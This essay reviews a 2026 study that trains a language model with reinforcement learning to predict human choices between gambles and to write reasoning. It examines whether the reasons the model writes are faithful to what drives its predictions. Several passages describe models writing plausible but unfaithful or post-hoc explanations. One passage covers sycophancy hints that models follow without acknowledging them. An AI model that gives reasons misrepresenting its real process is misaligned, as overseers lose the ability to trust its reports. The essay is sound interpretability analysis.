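# Do the reasons a language model writes for its choices show what drives its predictions?

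## Gambles, named biases and what makes an explanation faithful

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by adding its prediction to the text, then predicting again from the longer text. Many models now write out some reasoning before they give an answer. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, reads like a record of how the model arrived at the answer. It particularly interests psychologists because, if a model predicts what people will choose and also writes down reasons, those reasons might serve as a theory of why people choose as they do.

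*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choices between gambles. The model reads a description of two options, writes its reasoning, and then estimates what percentage of people would take each option. A second language model goes through the reasoning piece by piece and labels it. Many of the labels name cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of human judgement or choice from a standard of rationality. These labels describe the reasoning the model writes, which may not be what drives its predictions.

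The model acquired its skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues scored attempts mainly on how close the predicted percentage came to the percentage of people who had chosen the option. The score did not depend on whether the written reasons were true, so this kind of training can favour reasons that help the model predict but has no direct way to favour reasons that describe the model accurately.

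### One choice and the biases that bear on it

One of the choices that Zhu and colleagues use as an illustration runs as follows. Option A pays $27 for sure. Option B pays $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so for option B it is

0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $22.50 + $9.20 = $31.70.

B's expected value is $4.70 higher than A's, so someone who went by expected value alone would take B. But B pays $2 less than A nine times in ten, and $65 more one time in ten.

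Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble whose expected value is equal or higher. By definition, anyone who takes the $27 is risk averse in this choice. The term therefore describes what the person chose without explaining how they decided.

The certainty effect is narrower than risk aversion. People who show it disproportionately favour certain outcomes over merely probable ones, so the word "sure" in option A itself makes the option more attractive to them. A risk-averse person might also prefer a mild gamble to a wild one when neither offers any certainty, which the certainty effect does not explain. Risk aversion and the certainty effect both favour A over B, so a single decision to take the $27 is not enough to distinguish them.

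Probability weighting means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. People usually give small probabilities too much weight. If someone gives the 10% chance of $92 the weight of a 19% chance, option B looks better than its expected value, so this bias pushes in the opposite direction from the other two.

Loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than about making a gain of the same size, does not obviously apply here, because neither option can lose money. It applies only if someone already thinks of the $27 as their own and sees the $25 as a loss of $2.

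### Prospect theory

Psychologists have a mathematical theory that ties these biases together, and it shows how loosely the everyday names fit. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe a person's choice with two functions. The value function turns an amount of money x, measured from some reference point, into how good or bad it feels:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

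The exponents α and β set how quickly the feeling levels off as amounts grow. An exponent of 1 would mean no levelling off at all. The parameter λ sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. The weighting function turns a probability p into the weight it carries in the choice:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ controls the distortion for gains, and a value of 1 leaves every probability unchanged. The function for losses has the same form but its own parameter, δ.

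To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the medians of γ and δ were 0.61 and 0.69. With γ at 0.61, a probability of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.19 and a probability of 0.9 a weight of about 0.71. Moving from 0.9 to certainty therefore adds 0.29 to the weight, while moving from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.05. This steep rise near certainty is the certainty effect, so the separate items "certainty effect" and "probability weighting" in a list of biases refer to two ends of the same curve.

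For a gamble with two possible gains, the theory gives the better outcome the weight w(p) and the worse outcome whatever is left. The value of option B is then

v(25) + w(0.1) × [v(92) − v(25)] ≈ 17.0 + 0.186 × 36.5 ≈ 23.8,

against v(27) ≈ 18.2 for option A. With the median parameters, B wins easily. A value of 23.8 corresponds to a sure payment of about $36.60, which is more than the gamble's expected value, so prospect theory implies risk seeking in this choice. Almost all of that comes from the weighting function. The curve of the value function alone would bring the worth of B down from $31.70 to about $31.20, whereas the weighting alone would raise it to about $37.50. The certainty effect has little to work on, since B guarantees at least $25 and only the extra $67 is in doubt. Taking the $27 as the reference point, so that loss aversion applies, does not rescue option A either: the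 weighted loss comes to about 3.2 and the weighted gain to about 7.3.

The calculation agrees with how the students valued a similar gamble. Their median valuation of a 0.1 chance of $100 and a 0.9 chance of $50 was $59, above its expected value of $55. When the chance of the larger gain was 0.1 or less, 78% of the students' choices were risk seeking, and when it was 0.5 or more, 88% were risk averse. These were only 25 graduate students, and other people may choose differently. But the calculation shows that "people are risk averse" is a poor reason to expect most people to take the $27. In prospect theory, risk aversion results, for some gambles, from the value function and the weighting function acting together, so it is not a separate force alongside probability weighting.

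The lists of names in this kind of research also mix biases with decision rules. In the catalogue that Zhu and colleagues drew from their model's reasoning, the most frequent entry is "expected value", listed in the same column as loss aversion and the certainty effect. Expected value is a calculation and the usual standard for judging whether a choice is risk averse or risk seeking, so it can hardly be a departure from that standard. Risk aversion, the next most frequent entry, is also doubtful as a bias, because expected utility theory, the classical standard of rational choice, allows it. Zhu and colleagues take the prominence of these two entries as a reason to pay more attention to rational accounts of human choice. "Label" is a safer word than "bias" for all of these entries, since it covers decision rules as well.

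### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people will take option B, and writes that B has the higher expected value but many people prefer a sure thing. A reader who knows some psychology will probably find this convincing. Now suppose the network got the 60% from a much cruder rule, such as raising the estimate for whichever option has the largest prize. The explanation would sound just as convincing, but it would be wrong about how the model reached its prediction.

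Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. It can be either one without the other. Their clearest example is a system with an added component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones written by people. The component learns to write convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the system decides. They also describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes reflects the program's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to provide.

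Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is good, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility. So when Zhu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to pick the more reasonable of two chains of thought, the answers showed how reasonable the reasoning seemed, not whether it was faithful. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

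They also argue against all-or-nothing verdicts. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation and the process differ. It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A chain of thought about gambles might reflect what drives the model's prediction fairly well when one option has a far higher expected value, but poorly when the options are close.

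*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, explains why the reasons a model writes may not match what drives its answer. The network can work on a problem along several paths at once, with recall, rules of thumb and step-by-step calculation all contributing to the answer. A chain of thought is a single line of words, so at best it captures part of this. It can also be a post-hoc explanation, in which the model produces reasons for an answer it has already reached.

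### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the model, reasoning about options A and B, writes "People dislike uncertainty, so many will prefer the guaranteed $27," and the second model labels this thought "certainty effect". At least four different things could be right or wrong here.

The label may not describe the text correctly. "Risk aversion" would fit the sentence about as well, and a strict reader might say the sentence is too vague for either label. Researchers can test whether a label fits by giving the same sentences to several readers and checking whether they agree, without running the model that wrote them. Even perfect agreement would show only what the text is about.

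To find out whether the text affects the model's answer, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by deleting or replacing the sentence and checking whether the 60% changes. If it doesn't change, the sentence had no detectable effect, however well the label fits. If it does, the sentence's meaning is not necessarily the reason, because a model may need to write something before it answers without needing the meaning of what it writes. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved complex problems while writing rows of dots in place of reasoning, apparently because every extra fragment of text gives the network another round of computation.

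An explanation can leave out something decisive even if every sentence in it is true. The sentence about the guaranteed $27 might really lower the estimate for B, while the order of the options shifts it just as much and goes unmentioned. Pan and colleagues review cases in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, and the model wrote logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense depends both on whether the text affected the answer and on how much it omits.

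Even a chain of thought that faithfully describes how the model reached its prediction could still be wrong about how people made their choices. The model might work out the expected values, take some points off B for the certainty effect, and arrive at 60% exactly as it wrote, while the actual people looked at the $92 and decided on the spot. Different processes can lead to the same percentages. Asking the people would not fully settle the question, because human reports about reasons are also open to doubt.

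It also matters whose bias a label refers to. In the central study the model predicts other people's choices, so "certainty effect" in its reasoning describes those people and doesn't imply that the model itself prefers sure things. There is evidence that models' own choices can differ from human ones in these respects. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three psychological tests to five language models from 2024 and 2025 and to 360 people, and estimated the biases from the choices themselves. In a betting task with known odds, two of the models were more risk averse than people and three were less so. All five distorted probabilities more than people did, and Li and colleagues interpreted the distortion as making likely events seem even likelier and unlikely ones less likely. Tversky and Kahneman's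 students, by contrast, overweighted small chances. "Probability weighting" describes both patterns, but in the choice between A and B the students' pattern favours the gamble and the models' pattern favours the sure $27.

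## How a model is trained to predict choices and write its reasons

The percentages that the model learns to predict come from an online experiment that was then the largest on choices between gambles. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of gambles and asked them to choose one from each pair. At the end, they paid each person according to one of these choices, picked at random. The resulting dataset, choices13k, gives the share of participants who chose each option.

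Zhu and colleagues randomly set aside 1,462 of these problems for testing and trained the model on the other 13,102. They kept all copies of a repeated problem on the same side of the split. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts choices between gambles that were not in its training set, though these choices come from the same online experiment as the training data.

That experiment produced rather noisy choices. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with laboratory studies and found that the online choices were closer to fifty-fifty. This was true even when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, meaning it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and a better chance of reaching some amounts. Risk aversion is no reason to choose the worse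 gamble in such a pair. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some participants were guessing and that others chose inconsistently. Adding this kind of noise to a neural network trained on laboratory choices accounted for more than half of the difference between the datasets.

This noise makes it harder to interpret any bias the model names. If 29% of participants take the sure $27 in the choice described earlier, some may be risk averse and others may have clicked at random. A model that writes "many people are risk averse" and lowers its estimate for the gamble will predict well whether the 29% comes from risk aversion or random clicking.

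### From prompt to reward

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the backbone, or starting model. It is a fairly small language model with about seven billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They kept these fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, about 1% of the total.

The prompt describes the model as "a knowledgeable and insightful psychological theorist". It calls for step-by-step reasoning followed by the two percentages, in a fixed format that a program can read. So the prompt encourages psychological vocabulary even before any training.

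For each training problem the model writes 12 attempts of at most 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program then reads the predicted share for option B from each attempt and computes the outcome reward:

R = 1 − |predicted share for B − observed share for B|

A perfect prediction earns 1. The reward is 0 if either percentage is impossible or if the two don't add up to 100%.

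Zhu and colleagues also gave a format reward of up to 0.5. An attempt earned 0.25 for containing exactly one answer in the required format, and another 0.25 if the answer came after the reasoning. The second part made the model write something before answering, but it depended only on the position of the text, not its content. The model reached the full 0.5 within the first few training steps.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares the attempts at the same problem with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

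Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R₁₂)

Suppose 71% of people chose option B, and take four attempts instead of 12 to keep the arithmetic short. Their average reward is 0.925.

| Predicted share for B | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.89 | −0.035 |
| 0.65 | 0.94 | +0.015 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | +0.035 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.015 |

Training now makes the tokens of the second and third attempts more likely and those of the first and last less likely. To keep each update small, the training objective gives no further reward for raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its earlier value or lowering it below 0.8 times that value. It also includes a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities diverge from those of the backbone. Zhu and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 0.0001, so it probably restrains the text only weakly.

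### What the reward does to the text

None of these terms depends on whether the written reasons are true. Two attempts that both predict 0.75 get the same outcome reward, even if one calculates the expected values correctly and the other gets them wrong. Once every attempt earns the full format reward, it adds the same 0.5 to each total and to the average, so it no longer affects the advantages. From then on, apart from the weak pull towards the backbone, training makes a sentence more or less likely based only on the outcome reward for the number at the end of the attempt.

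This is arguably enough to produce good reasons. The model writes its reasoning first and bases its prediction partly on it, so training makes text that tends to lead to accurate numbers more common. Zhu and colleagues rely on this argument when they describe the reward as an incentive for useful chains of thought.

The method assigns one advantage to the whole attempt. In the third attempt above, every token gets the same +0.035, whether it belongs to the calculation of expected value, a remark about loss aversion or the prediction itself. This problem should partly correct itself over many attempts, because a remark with no influence on the prediction will turn up in better and worse attempts alike, and the increases and decreases in its probability will roughly cancel. But this also means that training does not particularly discourage the remark. If the backbone often mentioned loss aversion,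 the trained model can keep mentioning it about as often without using it for anything.

In an early attempt, Zhu and colleagues trained the model with the original version of the method, which also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The model ended up writing the same chain of thought for every problem. It calculated the expected values of both options, then predicted 50% for each, whatever the values were. This may be because 50% was the most common share in the human data. A reader who saw only one of these chains of thought might have thought the prediction was based on the calculation.

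The division causes trouble because it magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose four attempts predict 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 when the observed share is 0.71. Their rewards differ by at most 0.01, and the advantages are plus or minus 0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.005, turns them into plus or minus 1. The same division turns the largest advantages in the table into plus or minus 1.3, so a miss of one percentage point pushes the model nearly as hard as a miss of 11 points. Zhu and colleagues first tried other reward formulas and a bonus for diverse predictions, without success, and then dropped the division, which helped. When they compared three reward formulas again afterwards, the absolute gap gave the most stable training.

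### Training without reasons

Zhu and colleagues also trained the same backbone in two ways that involve no reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on problems paired with their correct answers, such as 29% for A and 71% for B, and learns to reproduce those answers token by token. The researchers prompt it only for the percentages.

The second way comes from Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in all kinds of psychological experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They computed the model's error only on the tokens that recorded a human response, so it learned to predict what people did and not the wording of the instructions. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised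 cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It doesn't state any reasons for its predictions, and Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that does.

They borrowed Centaur's training method but not the model itself. Their version trains the small Qwen model on only the gambling data, and it predicts percentages for a whole group, whereas Centaur predicts one person's choices. The training is close to ordinary fine-tuning, except that the error is calculated only from the percentages.

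Both kinds of fine-tuning treat the answer as text. If the right answer is 71, a model gets no direct credit for favouring 69 over 12, because both are the wrong tokens. The reinforcement learning reward depends on the size of the miss, so 69 gets a much higher reward than 12. But reinforcement learning takes much more computation. It ran for 80 hours on four high-end processors, while each fine-tuning run took about five hours on one processor of an older type.

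### How well the models predict

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss, so an error of 0.0148 corresponds to a miss of about 12 percentage points. The table includes two models by Peterson and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | Writes reasons first | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
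|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | yes | .0694 | 26 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | no | .0144 | 12 |
| Qwen, Centaur-style fine-tuning | no | .0155 | 12 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | yes | .0148 | 12 |
| Mixture of Theories | no | .0113 | 11 |
| Neural prospect theory | no | .0204 | 14 |

Reinforcement learning more than halved the typical prediction error, a large improvement for a reward that consists of a single number per attempt. But the three trained versions of Qwen did not differ significantly in accuracy. The statistical tests appear to treat their errors as separate samples, although all three models were tested on the same problems, so a paired comparison might have detected smaller differences. Even so, the differences can't be large. The reinforcement-learning model writes 500 to 650 tokens before it answers, and it predicts about as well as models that write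 nothing first.

A model can therefore predict these choices accurately without writing reasons, so the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy is not evidence that its reasons drive its predictions. The reasons could still drive predictions in that model, which learned to answer only after writing them. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately by exchanging the reasoning between models.

The two models by Peterson and colleagues take the payoffs and probabilities as numbers, not text. Neural prospect theory keeps the value function and the weighting function of prospect theory, but a neural network learns their shapes from the data. The Mixture of Theories model has two functions of each kind, and two further networks take the pair of gambles as input and determine how to blend the functions. One value function shows loss aversion, and the other treats gains and losses alike. One weighting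 function exaggerates small probabilities, and the other leaves probabilities unchanged. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model uses none of these functions and predicts a fixed, learned share.

The Mixture of Theories model uses a function called "loss aversion" in calculating its predictions. Anyone can see how much weight the function had for a given pair of gambles, or remove it and see how the predictions change. When a language model writes "loss aversion" in a chain of thought, the phrase's connection to the prediction still has to be established. The language model can handle gambles described in ordinary sentences and gives reasons that anyone can read, but the older model is easier to trust about what drives its predictions. The older model is also more accurate, but it was tested on a different set of problems, so the exact gap means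 little.

Other models that work from numbers do at least as well. Thomas and colleagues report an error of about .010 on choices13k for two standard machine-learning methods that also received features from psychological research, such as the probability that one gamble will pay more than the other. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines a psychological theory of choice with machine learning. It predicted people's choices more accurately than neural networks did on two large datasets. Thomas and colleagues also found that models trained on choices13k predicted laboratory choices less well. One neural network's error rose from .0130 on choices13k to .0194 on choices from a laboratory study. Zhu and colleagues tested their model only on choices13k, so some of what it learned may be specific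 to those participants.

### A smaller backbone

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a model with about two billion parameters. Both kinds of fine-tuning worked nearly as well as before, with errors of .0162 and .0163, or a typical miss of about 13 percentage points. Reinforcement learning did worse, with an error of .0526, or a typical miss of about 23 points.

The smaller model, Gemma, rarely calculated or compared expected values in its written reasoning, and the researchers think this probably contributed to its poor predictions. That would fit with the idea that the text affects the prediction, so a model that has to write before it answers will predict worse if its reasoning is poor. Gemma was able to learn to predict these choices, since it did so when it didn't have to write anything.

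The result could also be due to training that went badly, leaving both Gemma's predictions and its reasoning poor without either causing the other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in the model's own attempts, so if Gemma seldom produced a sound calculation, there was little for training to strengthen. Settings chosen for the larger model may also not have suited the smaller one. With a single small model, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

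### Old theories or new ones

Zhu and colleagues take the Gemma result as support for what they call the elicitation hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities and ideas the backbone already has. This implies, they point out, that their method would probably not have led a language model to discover prospect theory if the model had been trained only on texts from before Kahneman and Tversky published it. The model might still apply ideas from physics or computer science to human choices in ways that psychologists have not thought of, provided the backbone already had those ideas.

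Most of the evidence on the hypothesis comes from mathematics, and researchers still disagree about it. A common test gives the trained model and its backbone many attempts at each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases in which the trained model was more likely than its backbone to succeed on a single attempt but solved fewer different problems over many attempts. This is roughly what we would expect if training had concentrated on some of the backbone's solutions at the expense of others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that well-chosen training problems can take a model beyond its backbone, and that the standard method gets stuck because the model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves.

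That obstacle is smaller for gambles, where a poor prediction still gets some reward. If the observed share is 0.71, a prediction of 0.30 gets a reward of 0.59 and a prediction of 0.40 gets 0.69, so training can favour the better of two bad attempts. But the model still has to write an idea at least occasionally before training can make it more common. A theory of choice that appears in none of the 12 attempts gets no reward.

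Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a model's text has to change for its answers to improve. They gave 120 difficult competition problems in mathematics to a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On a single attempt, the base model solved 10.0% on average and the trained version 19.3%. Then they had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's. They did this for about 4% of tokens, and it raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Only making the base model begin with the word "Alright" raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have helped by changing how the model continued.

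Each replaced token also affects everything the base model writes after it, so 4% understates how much the text changes. Predicting choices between gambles also may not resemble solving competition problems. Zhu and colleagues did not run this kind of test, but they compared the text from before and after training. The model already calculated expected values and discussed people's attitudes to risk before training. It still did both afterward, and it referred more often to psychological factors and cognitive biases.

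## How the written reasons become a list of named biases

After training, the model writes several hundred words about every pair of gambles. To find the most common reasons, Zhu and colleagues cut this text into short pieces. They grouped pieces with similar content and, separately, had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, name the psychological effects in each piece.

The model usually writes its reasoning as a list, so a simple program can split it by searching for patterns such as a number and a full stop at the start of a line. Each item becomes one thought, whether it contains a single multiplication or a whole argument. If the model calculates the expected value of A in one item and of B in the next, compares them in a third, and puts all its remarks about psychology in a fourth, three of the four thoughts are about expected value.

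### A map of the thoughts

Zhu and colleagues compared the thoughts by content, using a small language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then used a method called t-SNE to reduce each list to a point on a flat map, and another, k-means, to divide the points into nine clusters. They named each cluster by summarising the thought at its centre.

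The researchers describe five kinds of reasoning. The model calculates expected values accurately, compares them roughly, considers psychological influences such as biases, and considers people's attitudes to risk and how widely the outcomes vary. The fifth kind is a final prediction that draws on some or all of the others, depending on how far apart the expected values are.

The weak point is that k-means works with distances on the map, and t-SNE does not preserve distances. It tries to preserve neighbourhoods. For each point i in the original data, it calculates how strongly every other point j counts as a neighbour:

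p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j. The sum runs over all the other points, so the neighbour strengths for i add up to 1. The method chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that points in crowded and sparse regions have about the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, tight and loose clusters tend to appear similar in size. t-SNE then moves the points on the map until the neighbour strengths there, calculated with a somewhat different formula, match the original ones as closely as possible.

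Suppose one point is at distance 1 from i and another is at distance 2, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the data gives 101 and 104, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The second point was twice as far from i as the first, and is now only 1.5% farther. t-SNE still draws the same map, because the addition multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

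Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any map with sharply separated clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters are barely separated. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters, and after they added a single point in the middle of the data, the map no longer showed two real clusters. Clusters on a map can still be real, since earlier proofs, which they review, show that t-SNE separates compact groups that are far enough apart in the original data. But we can't tell from the map alone which case we have. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) adds that researchers commonly read meaning into the distances between clusters, even though t-SNE does not preserve them.

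k-means also returns nine clusters whenever someone requests nine, even if the points form one even cloud. A good check would be to cluster the embeddings before flattening them, try several numbers of clusters, and see whether the same groups come back. Zhu and colleagues report no such check. As a rough description of what the model writes about, the five kinds are probably safe anyway, since a reader can find most of them in a single chain of thought. The description of the final prediction is more doubtful. It is a claim about how the model arrives at a number, and similarity between pieces of text can't establish that.

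### Names for the thoughts

GPT-4.1's labels do not depend on the map. For each thought, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a short prompt to list the "standard psychological effects or cognitive biases that are present", using only the most relevant established terms, without explanation. They then counted the labels for the fully trained model.

| Label | Count | Share of listed labels |
|---|---|---|
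| Expected value | 6,495 | 37.7% |
| Risk aversion | 5,210 | 30.2% |
| Loss aversion | 1,676 | 9.7% |
| Certainty effect | 1,453 | 8.4% |
| Risk seeking | 710 | 4.1% |
| Probability weighting | 470 | 2.7% |
| 27 other listed labels | 1,212 | 7.0% |

Expected value and risk aversion together make up about 68% of the listed labels. These counts exclude more than a hundred rarer labels that each appeared in fewer than 10 problems.

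A thought can get several labels, and a chain of thought can get the same label several times. So a model that spreads its arithmetic over more items tends to get more "expected value" labels, even if it doesn't rely on expected value more.

### What the labelling prompt contributes

The prompt gives expected value, loss aversion and risk aversion as examples. These are also the three most frequent labels, making up 78% of the listed total. Zhu and colleagues may have chosen them because they had read the text and knew what it was mostly about. But examples in a prompt also make a language model more likely to give those answers. The effect could be largest for expected value because it isn't a bias, so GPT-4.1 might often have left it out without the example. Repeating the labelling with other examples, or with none, would show how much the examples matter.

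GPT-4.1's labels depended on what the text contained, at least when differences were large, so it was not simply repeating the examples. It seldom gave the label "expected value" to text from the smaller model, Gemma, and its labels also shifted when Zhu and colleagues trained the main model on synthetic choices.

The prompt doesn't define any of its terms, so it gives GPT-4.1 no basis for choosing between "risk aversion" and "certainty effect" when it labels a remark about the guaranteed $27. So the gap between the two labels' counts, 5,210 and 1,453, may partly reflect which phrase GPT-4.1 tends to use. GPT-4.1 also receives each thought without the gamble it refers to, so when a thought mentions losses, it can't check whether losses were possible.

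Because GPT-4.1 can use any term, the same idea often appears under several names. "Assumption of equiprobability" has 49 mentions, "equiprobability bias" 41 and "assumption of equal probability" 12. Combined, they would rank ninth, just above ambiguity aversion. "Utility theory", "expected utility theory" and "expected utility" are also listed separately, as are "overweighting of small probabilities" and the broader "probability weighting". Merging these entries would hardly change the top of the table, but it would change the order further down, where most counts are below 100.

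Some labels, such as "risk perception" and "risk preference", don't show whether the thought was about people seeking risk or avoiding it. "Present bias" and "delay discounting", which are among the rarest labels, concern rewards that come later, but the descriptions of the gambles mention no delay. Either the model brought up an irrelevant idea or GPT-4.1 misread the thought.

Zhu and colleagues do not report comparing any of these labels with human coders' judgements. Such a comparison would not take long, because two psychologists could label a few hundred thoughts using written definitions.

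### Mentions and influence

An invented example shows what the counts leave out. Suppose the model is considering the choice between the sure $27 and the gamble, option B. It writes, "Neither option can lose money, so loss aversion should matter little. B's expected value is $4.70 higher. Some people will still want the guaranteed $27." It then predicts that 71% of people will take the gamble. GPT-4.1 might well return four labels for this reasoning, and each would add one to a count.

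Now suppose we delete one sentence at a time and let the model predict again, with the following invented results.

| Deleted sentence | Labels it produced | New prediction for B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion should matter little | Loss aversion | 71% | 0 |
| B's expected value is higher | Expected value | 55% | −16 |
| Some want the guaranteed $27 | Risk aversion, certainty effect | 74% | +3 |

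Three of the four labels are psychological, but almost all of the influence comes from the expected values. Loss aversion is counted even though it is dismissed in the sentence. The prompt has no separate category for effects that are considered and rejected in a thought, so GPT-4.1 has to either list them as present or leave them out. The last sentence has a small influence but produces two labels.

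The counts can also exaggerate the role of expected value. In the failed training run, the model always predicted 50%, whatever the values were, but its written reasons would still have been labeled "expected value" throughout.

Zhu and colleagues also prompted the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen, which normally answer without reasons, to reason step by step, and GPT-4.1 labelled what they wrote. During training, the label "expected value" became more common for the model with ordinary fine-tuning and less common for the one with Centaur-style fine-tuning. Yet the two models predict about equally well when they answer directly, so models with similar predictive accuracy can produce different label counts. The labels may still be more informative for the reinforcement-learning model, because nothing in the training of these two models rewarded them for writing useful reasons.

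Counting every mention of a hint, rather than only its use as a reason, can change a measurement a lot, even on the same text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which a language model had switched to a wrong answer after a hint in the question pointed to it, and used three automatic methods to judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models to check the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted only cases in which the hint served as a reason for the answer and was not just mentioned in passing, and found 69.7%.

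The methods disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with someone else's opinion. The search plus panel counted 97.3% of these cases as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search plus panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

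Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the sycophancy hints, the two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. If they had given positive verdicts at random, at their actual rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, they would have agreed in 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 53.7% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06, so the methods agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

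The labelling prompt for the gambles uses the word "present", which could mean either that the text mentions a bias or that it gives the bias as a reason for the choice. A stricter prompt could separate the two, but the results would still describe only the text.

### How well language models label reasoning

Language models can label reasoning very reliably when the categories are few and clear. For *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two researchers and a language model judged whether each of 100 chains of thought about mathematical problems mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 between the language model and each researcher, and 0.96 between the researchers.

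Agreement drops when the categories are finer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the consensus of two human coders matched the study's labels in 76.0% of about 500 cases with three categories, and in 96.2% after merging two of them. With three categories, agreement also varied by task: it was 98.6% on simple mathematical word problems and 61.6% on a mixed set of harder reasoning tasks.

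*MR-Align* (2025) uses 15 labels to describe the purpose of each reasoning step. Two people each gave one or two of these labels to 775 steps and chose exactly the same ones about half the time, with a kappa of 0.51. They agreed on 83% of steps when agreement only required one person's labels to include all of the other's. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones about as well as the two people agreed with each other. So the difficulty seems to come from the overlapping categories as much as from the language model.

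Labelling the reasons for the gambles was harder for GPT-4.1 because it had no fixed list to choose from. Some labels should still be fairly reliable, since a line like "0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92" is easy to recognise as an expected-value calculation. Whether a remark about a sure thing was labelled "risk aversion" or "certainty effect" is probably much less reliable, so the two counts added together would likely be more trustworthy than either alone.

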